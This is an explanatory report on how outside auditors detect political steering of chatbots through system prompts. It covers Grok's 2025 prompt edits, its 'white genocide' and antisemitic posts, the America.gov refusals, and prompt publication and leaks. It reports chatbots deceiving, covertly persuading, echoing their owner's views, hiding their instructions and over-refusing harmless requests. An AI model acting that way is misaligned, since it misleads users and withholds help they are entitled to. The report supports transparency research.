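# How outsiders audit the political steering of AI chatbots through system prompts

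## What is a system prompt, and how can an owner use it to change a chatbot's politics?

A system prompt is the written instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation. The operator can use it to set the chatbot's name and tone, list requests it should refuse, and specify how it should handle political questions. People who use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok rarely see these instructions, though they affect every answer. Because the instructions are ordinary prose, whoever controls them can change a chatbot's political answers quickly and without announcement by editing a sentence. The best documented case is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company (called xAI in 2025 and SpaceXAI by late 2026).

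In this report, the model is the trained network alone. The deployed system, which is what users interact with, combines the model with its system prompt, search tools and filters. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) makes the same distinction, because testing one does not necessarily test the other. The owner is the person or company that can decide how the deployed system behaves. Steering means deliberately changing that system so that its answers favour a political or moral position.

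### How a chatbot produces an answer

Timoneda describes the main stages of training, which happens before anyone writes a system prompt. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across huge collections of text, and stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. If asked for the capital of France at this stage, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions by showing it thousands of them alongside good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model then writes several answers to the same question, people rank them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of what the raters liked. Someone has to tell those raters what a good answer about abortion looks like, so training already involves political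 judgement.

After that, the weights stay the same until the developer trains a new release, a named version such as Grok 4.3. The remaining steps happen while the user waits for an answer. The operator's software puts the system prompt at the top of a text and the user's question further down, and the model continues the text. If the question concerns current events, the model may first search the web, and the results go into the same text. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that training stops well before polling day, so anything current about a race has to come from pages the model looks up and selects. A classifier, a program that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden, may block the question before the model reads it, and a filter may alter the answer before it reaches the user.

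Some systems also keep a memory of earlier conversations. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 American ChatGPT users ask their own accounts the same election questions with memory on and off (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is small, but it means two people testing ChatGPT may be testing slightly different systems.

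Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should cap rent increases. The system prompt reads, "You are a helpful assistant. Keep your answers short." The chatbot might reply that caps protect current tenants from sudden rises but can discourage building, and that much depends on how the cap is designed. Suppose the operator then adds one sentence to the prompt: "On housing questions, give particular weight to the rights of property owners." The chatbot might now begin with the argument that owners should be free to set their rents, then mention the risk that landlords will sell, and refer to tenants only briefly at the end. The model's weights are the same in both cases. Every statement in the second reply could be true, and a user who saw only that reply could not know that the operator had added the sentence.

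### Who can write instructions, and at which level

The operator may be a different company from the one that trained the model. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy with the model's developer at the top, then the businesses that build products on the model, then the user. In its example, the developer's prompt asks for a helpful assistant, a business adds that recipes must be healthy, and the user asks what to cook. OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, sets out such an order of precedence. Users can often save standing preferences, but these rank lowest. A company that both trains the model and runs the app, as OpenAI and SpaceXAI do, writes the instructions at both upper levels.

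Each party sees only its own instructions, so a business whose product starts to show a slant cannot tell whether its own instructions caused it, the developer's did, or both. Asking the chatbot may not help, because the prompt may tell it not to reveal its instructions. Neumann and colleagues cite a template Microsoft suggests to its business customers that tells the model to decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent".

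Businesses and programmers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it questions directly. The consumer app adds the company's own prompt and filters to the same model, and the API may carry different instructions, so the two can answer the same question differently. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 through their APIs to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 midterm races, three times per race. According to a Taiwanese news report, 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), GPT named a major-party candidate in 1,111 of its 1,437 answers, and 1,082 of those were Democrats (97%). Grok named one in 1,038 answers, and 952 of those were Republicans (92%). These percentages leave out the remaining answers, most of which were refusals. As shares of all answers, they fall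 to 75% for GPT and 66% for Grok.

The consumer apps refused the same question. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises OpenAI's reply that a test of the developer interface (API) does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about the wording of the test, but it does not rule out the lean. Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the study, reports that Parikh later got the apps to name candidates with simple rewording, and that their choices largely matched those from the API.

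The API does not give access to a bare model either. Each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions", but they could also be technical directions for using the search tool, and nobody outside the company can say. When Parikh turned search off for a sample of 30 races and supplied the candidates' names, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked a Democrat in the other three. Supplying the names also changed the question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search, but it suggests that Grok's Republican picks depended heavily on what it looked up.

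### Editing the prompt compared with retraining

An owner who wants different political answers can rewrite the system prompt or retrain the model. Rewriting the prompt costs almost nothing. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found researchers praising them because a deployer can change behaviour at once, without retraining, by editing text that anyone on the staff can read. Companies often use such edits to hurriedly fix problems. Retraining requires new examples or rankings, computing time and testing. Timoneda notes, however, that a developer can repeat only the later stages of training for each release, with new rules for the raters, which is far cheaper than building a new model.

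A change to the prompt is also easy to undo, since the owner can paste the old text back. A company can return to an older set of weights too, but it then loses any other improvements in the newer release.

For an owner who wants to hide political steering, changing the system prompt is riskier than training the model. Most companies keep both their prompts and their training methods confidential, but a prompt is written in plain language, so if it leaks, a journalist can quote the offending line. A preference trained into the model through the ranking of answers is spread across billions of weights, and an outsider can only infer it from the model's behaviour.

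Training is more reliable than prompting. The 2026 review by Neumann and colleagues collects many reports of models failing to follow their instructions. Several of the studies it covers found that models follow values from their training, such as helpfulness, more dependably than values written into a prompt. Instructions can also lose their effect in long conversations or have unintended effects. One researcher quoted in the review describes people who write prompts as "essentially operating blind". Steering by prompt is fast and cheap but somewhat erratic, so an owner who wants a lasting change has good reason to follow the edit with training.

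### What happens when information moves into the system prompt

*Position is Power* directly tests how much it matters that a piece of text sits in the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues used 50 descriptions, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "union leader", to tell models who the user was, rather than giving them political orders. They put the description either in the system prompt, as a statement that the model was talking to a socialist, or at the start of the user's message, as a statement beginning "I am". Other conditions only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, and a control left it out. The six models, a large and a small one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all date from 2024.

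In the first experiment each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of user. A separate program scored how negative every description was. Write $s_{i,j}$ for the negativity of the description of group $j$ when the reader belongs to group $i$. The bias for group $j$ is then the gap between the harshest and the mildest version:

$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

If a model describes centrists in the same tone to everybody, $B_j$ for centrists is zero. The researchers averaged $B_j$ over all groups in the system-prompt condition, did the same for the user-message condition, and subtracted the second average from the first.

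When the identity was stated outright, the difference was positive for five of the six models. It was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.335), followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.227), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.197), GPT-4o (0.127) and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B (0.062). For GPT-4o-mini it was close to zero (−0.003). Within each company, the larger model had the larger difference. When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo"; for a nationalist, it wrote that centrists lack courage and conviction. When the same readers introduced themselves in their own messages, it gave both a bland paragraph describing centrists as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

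In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as allocating organ transplants. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the control than stating it in the user's message did. The differences were modest, though, and the paper's error bars show variation between groups, not statistical significance.

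The system-prompt version also told the model to answer in a way "true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained no such request. Some of the gap may come from that extra instruction rather than from position, which weakens the title's claim about placement. The evidence for steering is less affected, because either way a line or two that the user cannot see turned a neutral description into a hostile one. It is unclear whether current models react as strongly.

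### Why outsiders test for steering

Many people already use chatbots for political information, and chatbots instructed to persuade can change attitudes substantially. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of 5,273 US adults surveyed by Pew in October 2026 were using chatbots for information about the midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that estimates run as high as 40%, depending on the question. Among those using chatbots this way in the Pew survey, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy and conceal that aim. Support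 for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, but showing people its purpose and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade roughly halved the change in attitudes among 3,208 Americans. Both studies used chatbots designed to persuade, and the British study chose issues on which people had proved persuadable, so a slight slant in everyday answers would presumably have less effect per conversation. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports an experiment closer to covert steering, in which Democrats and Republicans who unknowingly used a liberal or conservative model moved toward its bias, whatever their own party.

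Users can be warned only about instructions that someone has found. An outside audit is a test of a deployed system by people who do not work for its owner. These auditors can question the chatbot through its app or API, record its answers and refusals, and read any system prompts that have leaked or that the company has published. They cannot inspect the training data or observe the model's internal computations.

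This makes it easy to mistake a political lean for deliberate steering. A model can come out of training with political tendencies that nobody asked for, because of the text it learned from or because raters preferred certain answers. For example, xAI's leadership had presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too progressive. Yet *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when researchers asked Americans to judge the major models of late summer 2025, they rated Grok the most left-wing, which is very unlikely to have been the owner's plan. GPT's preference for Democrats may also be an unintended result of training. It persisted without web search, Parikh places it in the weights, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Developers disclose only part of what they do, and Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which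 step produced a given answer. A lopsided set of answers is therefore not enough to show steering, because an auditor also needs evidence that someone changed the system on purpose.

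## Which cases of steering came to light, and how?

### Google's Gemini images, February 2024

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks users were sharing its inaccurate pictures of historical scenes. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes images that showed people of various ethnicities and often played down or left out white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke", as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024). On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

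Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but had failed to make exceptions for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He added that Google had not wanted it to refuse images of any particular group.

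Google therefore chose the general preference on purpose but, by its own account, did not choose the results that caused the outcry. Whether this counts as steering depends on whether one looks at the preference or the results. Raghavan did not say whether the preference came from written instructions or from training, and outsiders could not tell from the images alone. Because the feature was new, critics also had no earlier version to compare the strange output with.

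### Grok's sources on Musk and Trump, February to April 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and within days the chatbot was embarrassing its owner. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) collected examples: Grok named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation, and put Donald Trump first when a user asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. xAI dealt with the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases.

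Quick fixes of this kind are common. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites Drew Breunig, who reviewed the 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude and found many "hotfixes". One touched on politics without favouring anyone. It had Claude recognise Trump as president, which Claude could not have learned from training data that ended in October 2024.

On 23 February, X users who had read Grok's prompt itself reported another edit, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, describes the prompt as open for users to review, though The Decoder points out that it also told Grok never to display it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that this rule was only meant to stop the prompt from appearing in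 answers by accident.

Babuschkin confirmed the edit almost immediately. He said that a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made it without asking anyone, and that Musk was never involved. The company's review before a larger update had reportedly missed it. xAI removed the line after users complained. When Nolan then asked Grok the question, its answer was that Musk "amplifies disinformation". Accounts describe the episode as brief but don't include when the employee added the line.

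Babuschkin also counted the affair as a success for openness, since users could read the prompt and caught the problem. That is partly fair, but users did the checking that xAI's own reviewers had failed to do. The prompt also didn't show who had asked for the line, so the statement about Musk rests on Babuschkin's word.

Seven weeks later Grok's answers on the same subject changed again, but this time nobody could quote a line from the system prompt to explain it. On 13 April The Decoder reported that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and instead answered that the largest source was difficult to identify. Rewording the question made no difference, and Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied similarly. Grok had also become more guarded about climate change, saying that its "threat level" depended "on perspective and priorities". The reporter took the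 consistency as a sign that xAI had changed the behaviour on purpose.

According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. If so, the cause was further training or some other control that outsiders cannot see. When someone asked for more openness about those other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". One journalist's queries cannot rule out an unintended side effect. Still, the two releases gave the same answer, which hints at a shared cause, perhaps a filter or a source of search results.

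### "White genocide", May 2025

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging its account in a public thread. On 14 May 2025, Grok replied to many of them with a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Grok responded to a picture of a dog with a similar lecture. When users told Grok that it was off topic, it apologised and went straight back to discussing South Africa.

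According to The Decoder, New York Times investigative reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern. Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, Platformer notes, before it posted a statement late on Thursday. At about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which xAI said broke its internal policies. The company promised to publish its prompts and to tighten its review of edits. In February it had at least described the person responsible. This time it gave no hint.

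Suspicion fell on Musk because he comes from South Africa and often shares claims about discrimination and violence against white people there. He posted several more afterward. The Trump administration had also just granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans. These facts give several people a possible motive but don't show who was responsible.

Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of its altered prompt, but Platformer warned that chatbots make things up and that Grok deserved particular distrust. The way Grok malfunctioned was better evidence that its prompt had been edited. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot very fast, without regard for side effects, would edit its prompt. xAI's statement confirmed the edit, but not the wording Grok had given Tufekci.

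The edit was easy to catch because Grok raised the claim even with people who hadn't asked about South Africa. If it had raised the claim only with people who had, far fewer of them would have had reason to suspect an instruction.

On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder wrote that this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. But the replies about South Africa had stopped the day before, so this explanation works only if some of the instruction was still in place. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

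### The July 2025 edits and the antisemitic posts

Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and relying on outlets such as Rolling Stone and Media Matters. In early July, xAI rewrote the prompt in line with these complaints, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). The previous version, about two months old, had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new version instructed it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate.

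Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI's capabilities and dangers, dated the edit to Monday 7 July, but Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, places it over the 4 July holiday weekend. Users also noticed the answers, and at least one reported a reply that said electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

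This edit appeared in the prompt that xAI had made public. The company had disowned the February and May edits, but it did not disown this one. Quiroz-Gutierrez still found it unclear whether Musk was behind it.

On 8 July Grok published a series of antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The new prompt was an obvious suspect to anyone who had read it, but xAI blamed a software update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the apology reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the update had given Grok's account on X "deprecated instructions", old text that should no longer have been in use, and that the underlying model was not at fault. The update was active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

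To find the responsible lines, xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stopped. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. On this account, Grok had copied the extremism of the posts around it. Musk likewise said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

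None of the three is the "politically incorrect" line that users and journalists had been reading in the public prompt, though the first is similar in spirit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* conflates them, treating that line as part of the faulty prompt. If xAI's account is right, the line people blamed was at most a contributing cause. xAI said that it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system, and it published the new prompt.

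Musk announced another change himself. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, in line with Musk's own view, and describes a New York Times study that tracked the shift across thousands of answers. It is unclear from the exchange whether Musk's staff edited a prompt or did something else. A single pair of answers to such an open question is also weak evidence of how far Grok's answers as a whole had shifted.

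### Musk's reason for the changes

Musk defends the steering as a correction of a lean that was already there. In a post on 13 July 2025, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain of left-wing bullshit", a much smaller mountain from the right, and little in the middle. A model trained on such text would lean left unless somebody pushed it the other way. Musk has also promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and as the most "based" of the chatbots, which Platformer explains as meaning the least compromised by liberal dogma.

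Some evidence places Grok to the left of its rivals. The Americans who rated chatbots for *AI's Political Architecture* put Grok furthest to the left even in late summer 2025, after the July edits, and The Decoder mentions earlier research that found Grok 2 to the left of ChatGPT. Hansen, however, thinks Grok has always leaned further right than its rivals.

If Musk is right about the training data, that could justify telling Grok to be wary of opinions in the press. It would not justify telling Grok to ignore sources critical of two named men, or the edit that led Grok to tell a baseball podcast about South African farmers. xAI disowned both of those edits, so Musk never had to defend them as corrections. His argument fits only the July prompt, and even that prompt told Grok to presume bias in the media, the target of his complaints, rather than to weigh left and right evenly.

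Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) objects above all to Grok checking Musk's posts before it answers controversial questions. In December 2026, *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) mocked Vice President JD Vance for accusing AI developers of slipping their own views into chatbots while apparently sparing Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it".

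### America.gov and the reports of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a government chatbot that helps people find federal services and runs on both Gemini and Grok. It contradicted him immediately when Associated Press reporters asked about fraud in the 2020 election, a third Trump term and the causes of climate change, giving answers that followed federal records and the Constitution. The reporters asked about the election again while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, and the site replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same response about his impeachments and felony convictions, according to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026).

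The headline on that article says that the White House made the chatbot stop, but the Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) says it is unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. It also reports that on 30 September the chatbot refused to discuss past elections but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

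*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) gives a fuller record of that second day. At about 9:15 a.m., Lotz asked who won in 2020 and got a refusal. A colleague in Arkansas asked and got Biden's total of 306 electoral votes. Another, in Florida, found that the response changed with the wording of the question. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers much like those of launch day.

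David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A factual question on a charged subject may be so close to the model's limit that chance determines whether the model treats it as too political. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might explain the pattern but said the site's guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The White House said only that America.gov "will continue to be updated".

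Colleagues got different answers on the same morning, which fits Nesting's account well. It would also fit a hurried edit that reached some users before others and that someone then withdrew, and the record does not show which happened. In either case, the chatbot stopped contradicting Trump about the 2020 election and refused to answer instead, without adopting his version of events.

Two reports from October 2026 describe borderline cases of political steering. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an owner using hidden instructions to protect itself, with no party or ideology involved. Convovo's midterm test, in which GPT chose Democrats and Grok chose Republicans, found a lean but no change over time. A run across all 479 races, with search off and the candidates' names and parties supplied, agreed with Parikh's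 smaller sample. 林 reports that Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Nobody has produced an instruction that explains Grok's preference for Republicans.

### How outsiders found each case

| Case | What gave it away | How long it lasted | The owner's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Images | About three weeks, until Google paused pictures of people | Tuning for variety that lacked exceptions |
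| Grok told to ignore critical sources, February 2025 | The prompt | Brief; start date not reported | An employee acted without approval |
| Grok stops naming Musk and Trump, April 2025 | Answers | Still in place when reported | xAI said the prompt had not changed |
| "White genocide" replies, 14 May 2025 | Answers | Several hours | An unauthorized edit by an unnamed person |
| "Politically incorrect" line, July 2025 | The prompt, then answers | In force from about 4–7 July | Musk had complained that Grok parroted the media |
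| Antisemitic posts, 7–8 July 2025 | Answers | 16 hours | An update brought back old instructions |
| "Greatest threat" answer, 2025 | Musk's promise, then the answer | Not reported | Musk said he would fix it |
| America.gov refusals, September 2026 | Answers | On and off for about a day | None beyond "updates" |

Outsiders found only two of these cases by reading a prompt, and in both they could quote the sentence they objected to. The rest surfaced because the output was grossly irrelevant or offensive, or because people were already watching how chatbots answered the question. A mild slant on rent control or trade policy would not have drawn attention in any of these ways, so the list probably over-represents clumsy edits.

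It probably over-represents Grok as well. Most chatbot conversations are private, but Grok answers many questions in public threads on X, where thousands of people can see a bad reply and compare it with others. Since May 2025 xAI has also published prompts that many rivals keep confidential. Grok's six rows in the table are therefore little evidence of how much steering other companies do.

Outsiders also never independently established who had made a change or why. Everything known about who made the February and May 2025 edits comes from xAI, which had an obvious stake in who was held responsible.

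## What can a leaked or published system prompt prove?

The system prompt is the one part of a deployed system that an outsider can read as a plain instruction from the owner. In February 2025, a single sentence in Grok's system prompt showed that somebody at xAI had told it to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. Users sometimes obtain and share prompts that a company has kept private, and a few companies publish their own. *System Prompts Leaks*, a running collection of prompts that users obtained, includes texts for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2.

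### Which companies publish their prompts

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight developers and lists only two, Anthropic and xAI, as publishing the system prompts of their main chatbots. In November 2025 the other six, OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese companies, were not publishing theirs.

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes the archive as it stood this September, with a page for each model that includes dated earlier versions. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026. The archive is also up to date. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and Willison was comparing it with its predecessor the next day.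 But the archive covers only the Claude.ai website and the phone apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the updates do not apply to the API, and Willison regrets that the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork are missing.

xAI put its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store files together with every past version, in May 2025. By that November the repository held prompts for Grok's chat assistant, for the bot that replies on X and for a feature that explains posts. It also held text that xAI places ahead of requests sent through the API. About a year after the repository opened, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed it as public. A listing cannot show whether the files match a later release such as Grok 4.7, and in 2025 xAI's staff were updating them by hand.

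| Company | What it publishes | Old versions | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompts for Claude.ai and the phone apps | Kept, with dates | API, Claude Code, Cowork, instructions for tools and features |
| xAI | Prompts for the Grok assistant, the bot on X and some other uses | Kept by GitHub since May 2025 | At least one text in use in July 2025 was missing |
| OpenAI | The Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour | Dated versions | ChatGPT's prompt |
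| Google | No Gemini prompt as of November 2025 | None | Gemini's prompt |

A company that publishes its system prompts may disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, testing and how people use the models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. xAI tied for the lowest score at 14, well below Google, even though xAI publishes its prompts and Google does not. The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into answering the researchers, and xAI submitted no report. Even so, a reader of Grok's prompts learns little about its training, where an owner can also change its politics.

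### Reading a change in Grok's prompt

An archive of old prompts lets an outsider compare two versions and see exactly which words the owner added or removed. xAI published its first batch of prompts on 16 May 2025. That batch described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The version in force until July told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The early July replacement told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

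Both versions encourage skepticism of the press, but the May text let Grok judge whether a particular newspaper was right. The July text partly settled that question in advance, and only for media sources. That is fairly good evidence of a political aim, especially after Musk's complaints about the press. A careful reader should still quote the qualifiers. The line about the media covered "subjective viewpoints", which on its face excludes factual reporting, and the prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if Grok could substantiate them, though a model may not follow distinctions this fine.

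Willison (2025) recorded two further edits on 15 July, this time to the prompts for Grok 4. xAI had found that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The prompt contained no instruction to run that search. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* describes instructions to seek sources from all sides of a controversy, and reports Willison's view that Grok had come to consult Musk's views through a chain of inferences.

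xAI responded with a new line. Answers now had to come from Grok's independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The other edit dealt with questions about Grok itself, after a web search for its surname had turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. On such questions, it read, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". xAI later appended "even when asked", presumably because the first wording had left room for users who requested a search.

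The 15 July edits show that xAI knew about the searches for Musk's views and, at least officially, wanted them to stop. These edits steered Grok away from its owner's opinions, so a change to a political instruction is not by itself a sign of steering toward them. The earlier prompt is just as informative, because it contained no instruction to consult Musk and his views still appeared in Grok's answers.

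The date of a change to a prompt can be evidence of why the company made it. Fable 5.1's prompt gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. It is reasonable to infer that the lawsuit prompted the section, though Anthropic could have drafted it earlier. Willison now runs a program that checks the archive daily and has an OpenAI model summarise each change, because he is concerned that Claude's own instructions might bias its summary.

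### What Anthropic and OpenAI write about politics

Anthropic mostly instructs Claude to show restraint on politics. Briefly's *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* lists the rules the company described in late 2025: avoid "unsolicited political opinions", keep to the facts and represent "multiple perspectives". Unlike the July Grok prompt, these rules don't tell the chatbot to presume that any group of sources is biased. An outsider who catches Claude volunteering a view on abortion can therefore point to the rule it broke. Grok, by contrast, would have been following its instructions if it had dismissed a newspaper's opinion as biased.

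Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, then reinforces this through the system prompt in every Claude.ai conversation. If so, the published prompt shows only the second step, and deleting its lines about political viewpoints would probably leave much of the behaviour in place.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behaviour the company wants but does not reveal the text ChatGPT receives. The 27 October version forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as one way of steering, which would cover an answer about rent control that barely mentions tenants. On a moral question such as euthanasia, the model should normally give the relevant context and take no stance.

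Businesses that build on the model can override that default. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the correct response is "No", followed by an argument against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It gives businesses broad latitude to write such instructions, although its usage policies prohibit some forms of deception.

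OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates a stricter commitment, never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI also promises further transparency when it uses such messages to adapt behaviour "in significant ways". These commitments are more specific than anything in Grok's prompts, but outsiders cannot check them without ChatGPT's prompt. OpenAI decides which changes are significant, and even a leaked prompt might not show whether a slant was intentional.

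On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. The political guidance seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the "red-line" principles, which include the commitment on system messages, unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because they seem to want it, which would be sycophancy.

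### Is a leaked text genuine?

A circulated prompt may be incomplete, and a chatbot may have paraphrased or invented it. Two texts for Grok 3 from April 2025 show how this can mislead. *Grok 3 System Prompt* (leaked-system-prompts, 2025), dated 23 April, is a neat summary with headings that describes Grok as "created by xAI". *Grok (x.ai) prompt* (phrawzty, 2025), posted four days later, is plainer, lists the tools in full sentences and describes Grok as "built by xAI". Someone comparing the two might report that xAI had rewritten the prompt that week, when the differences may only come from the chatbot's paraphrasing.

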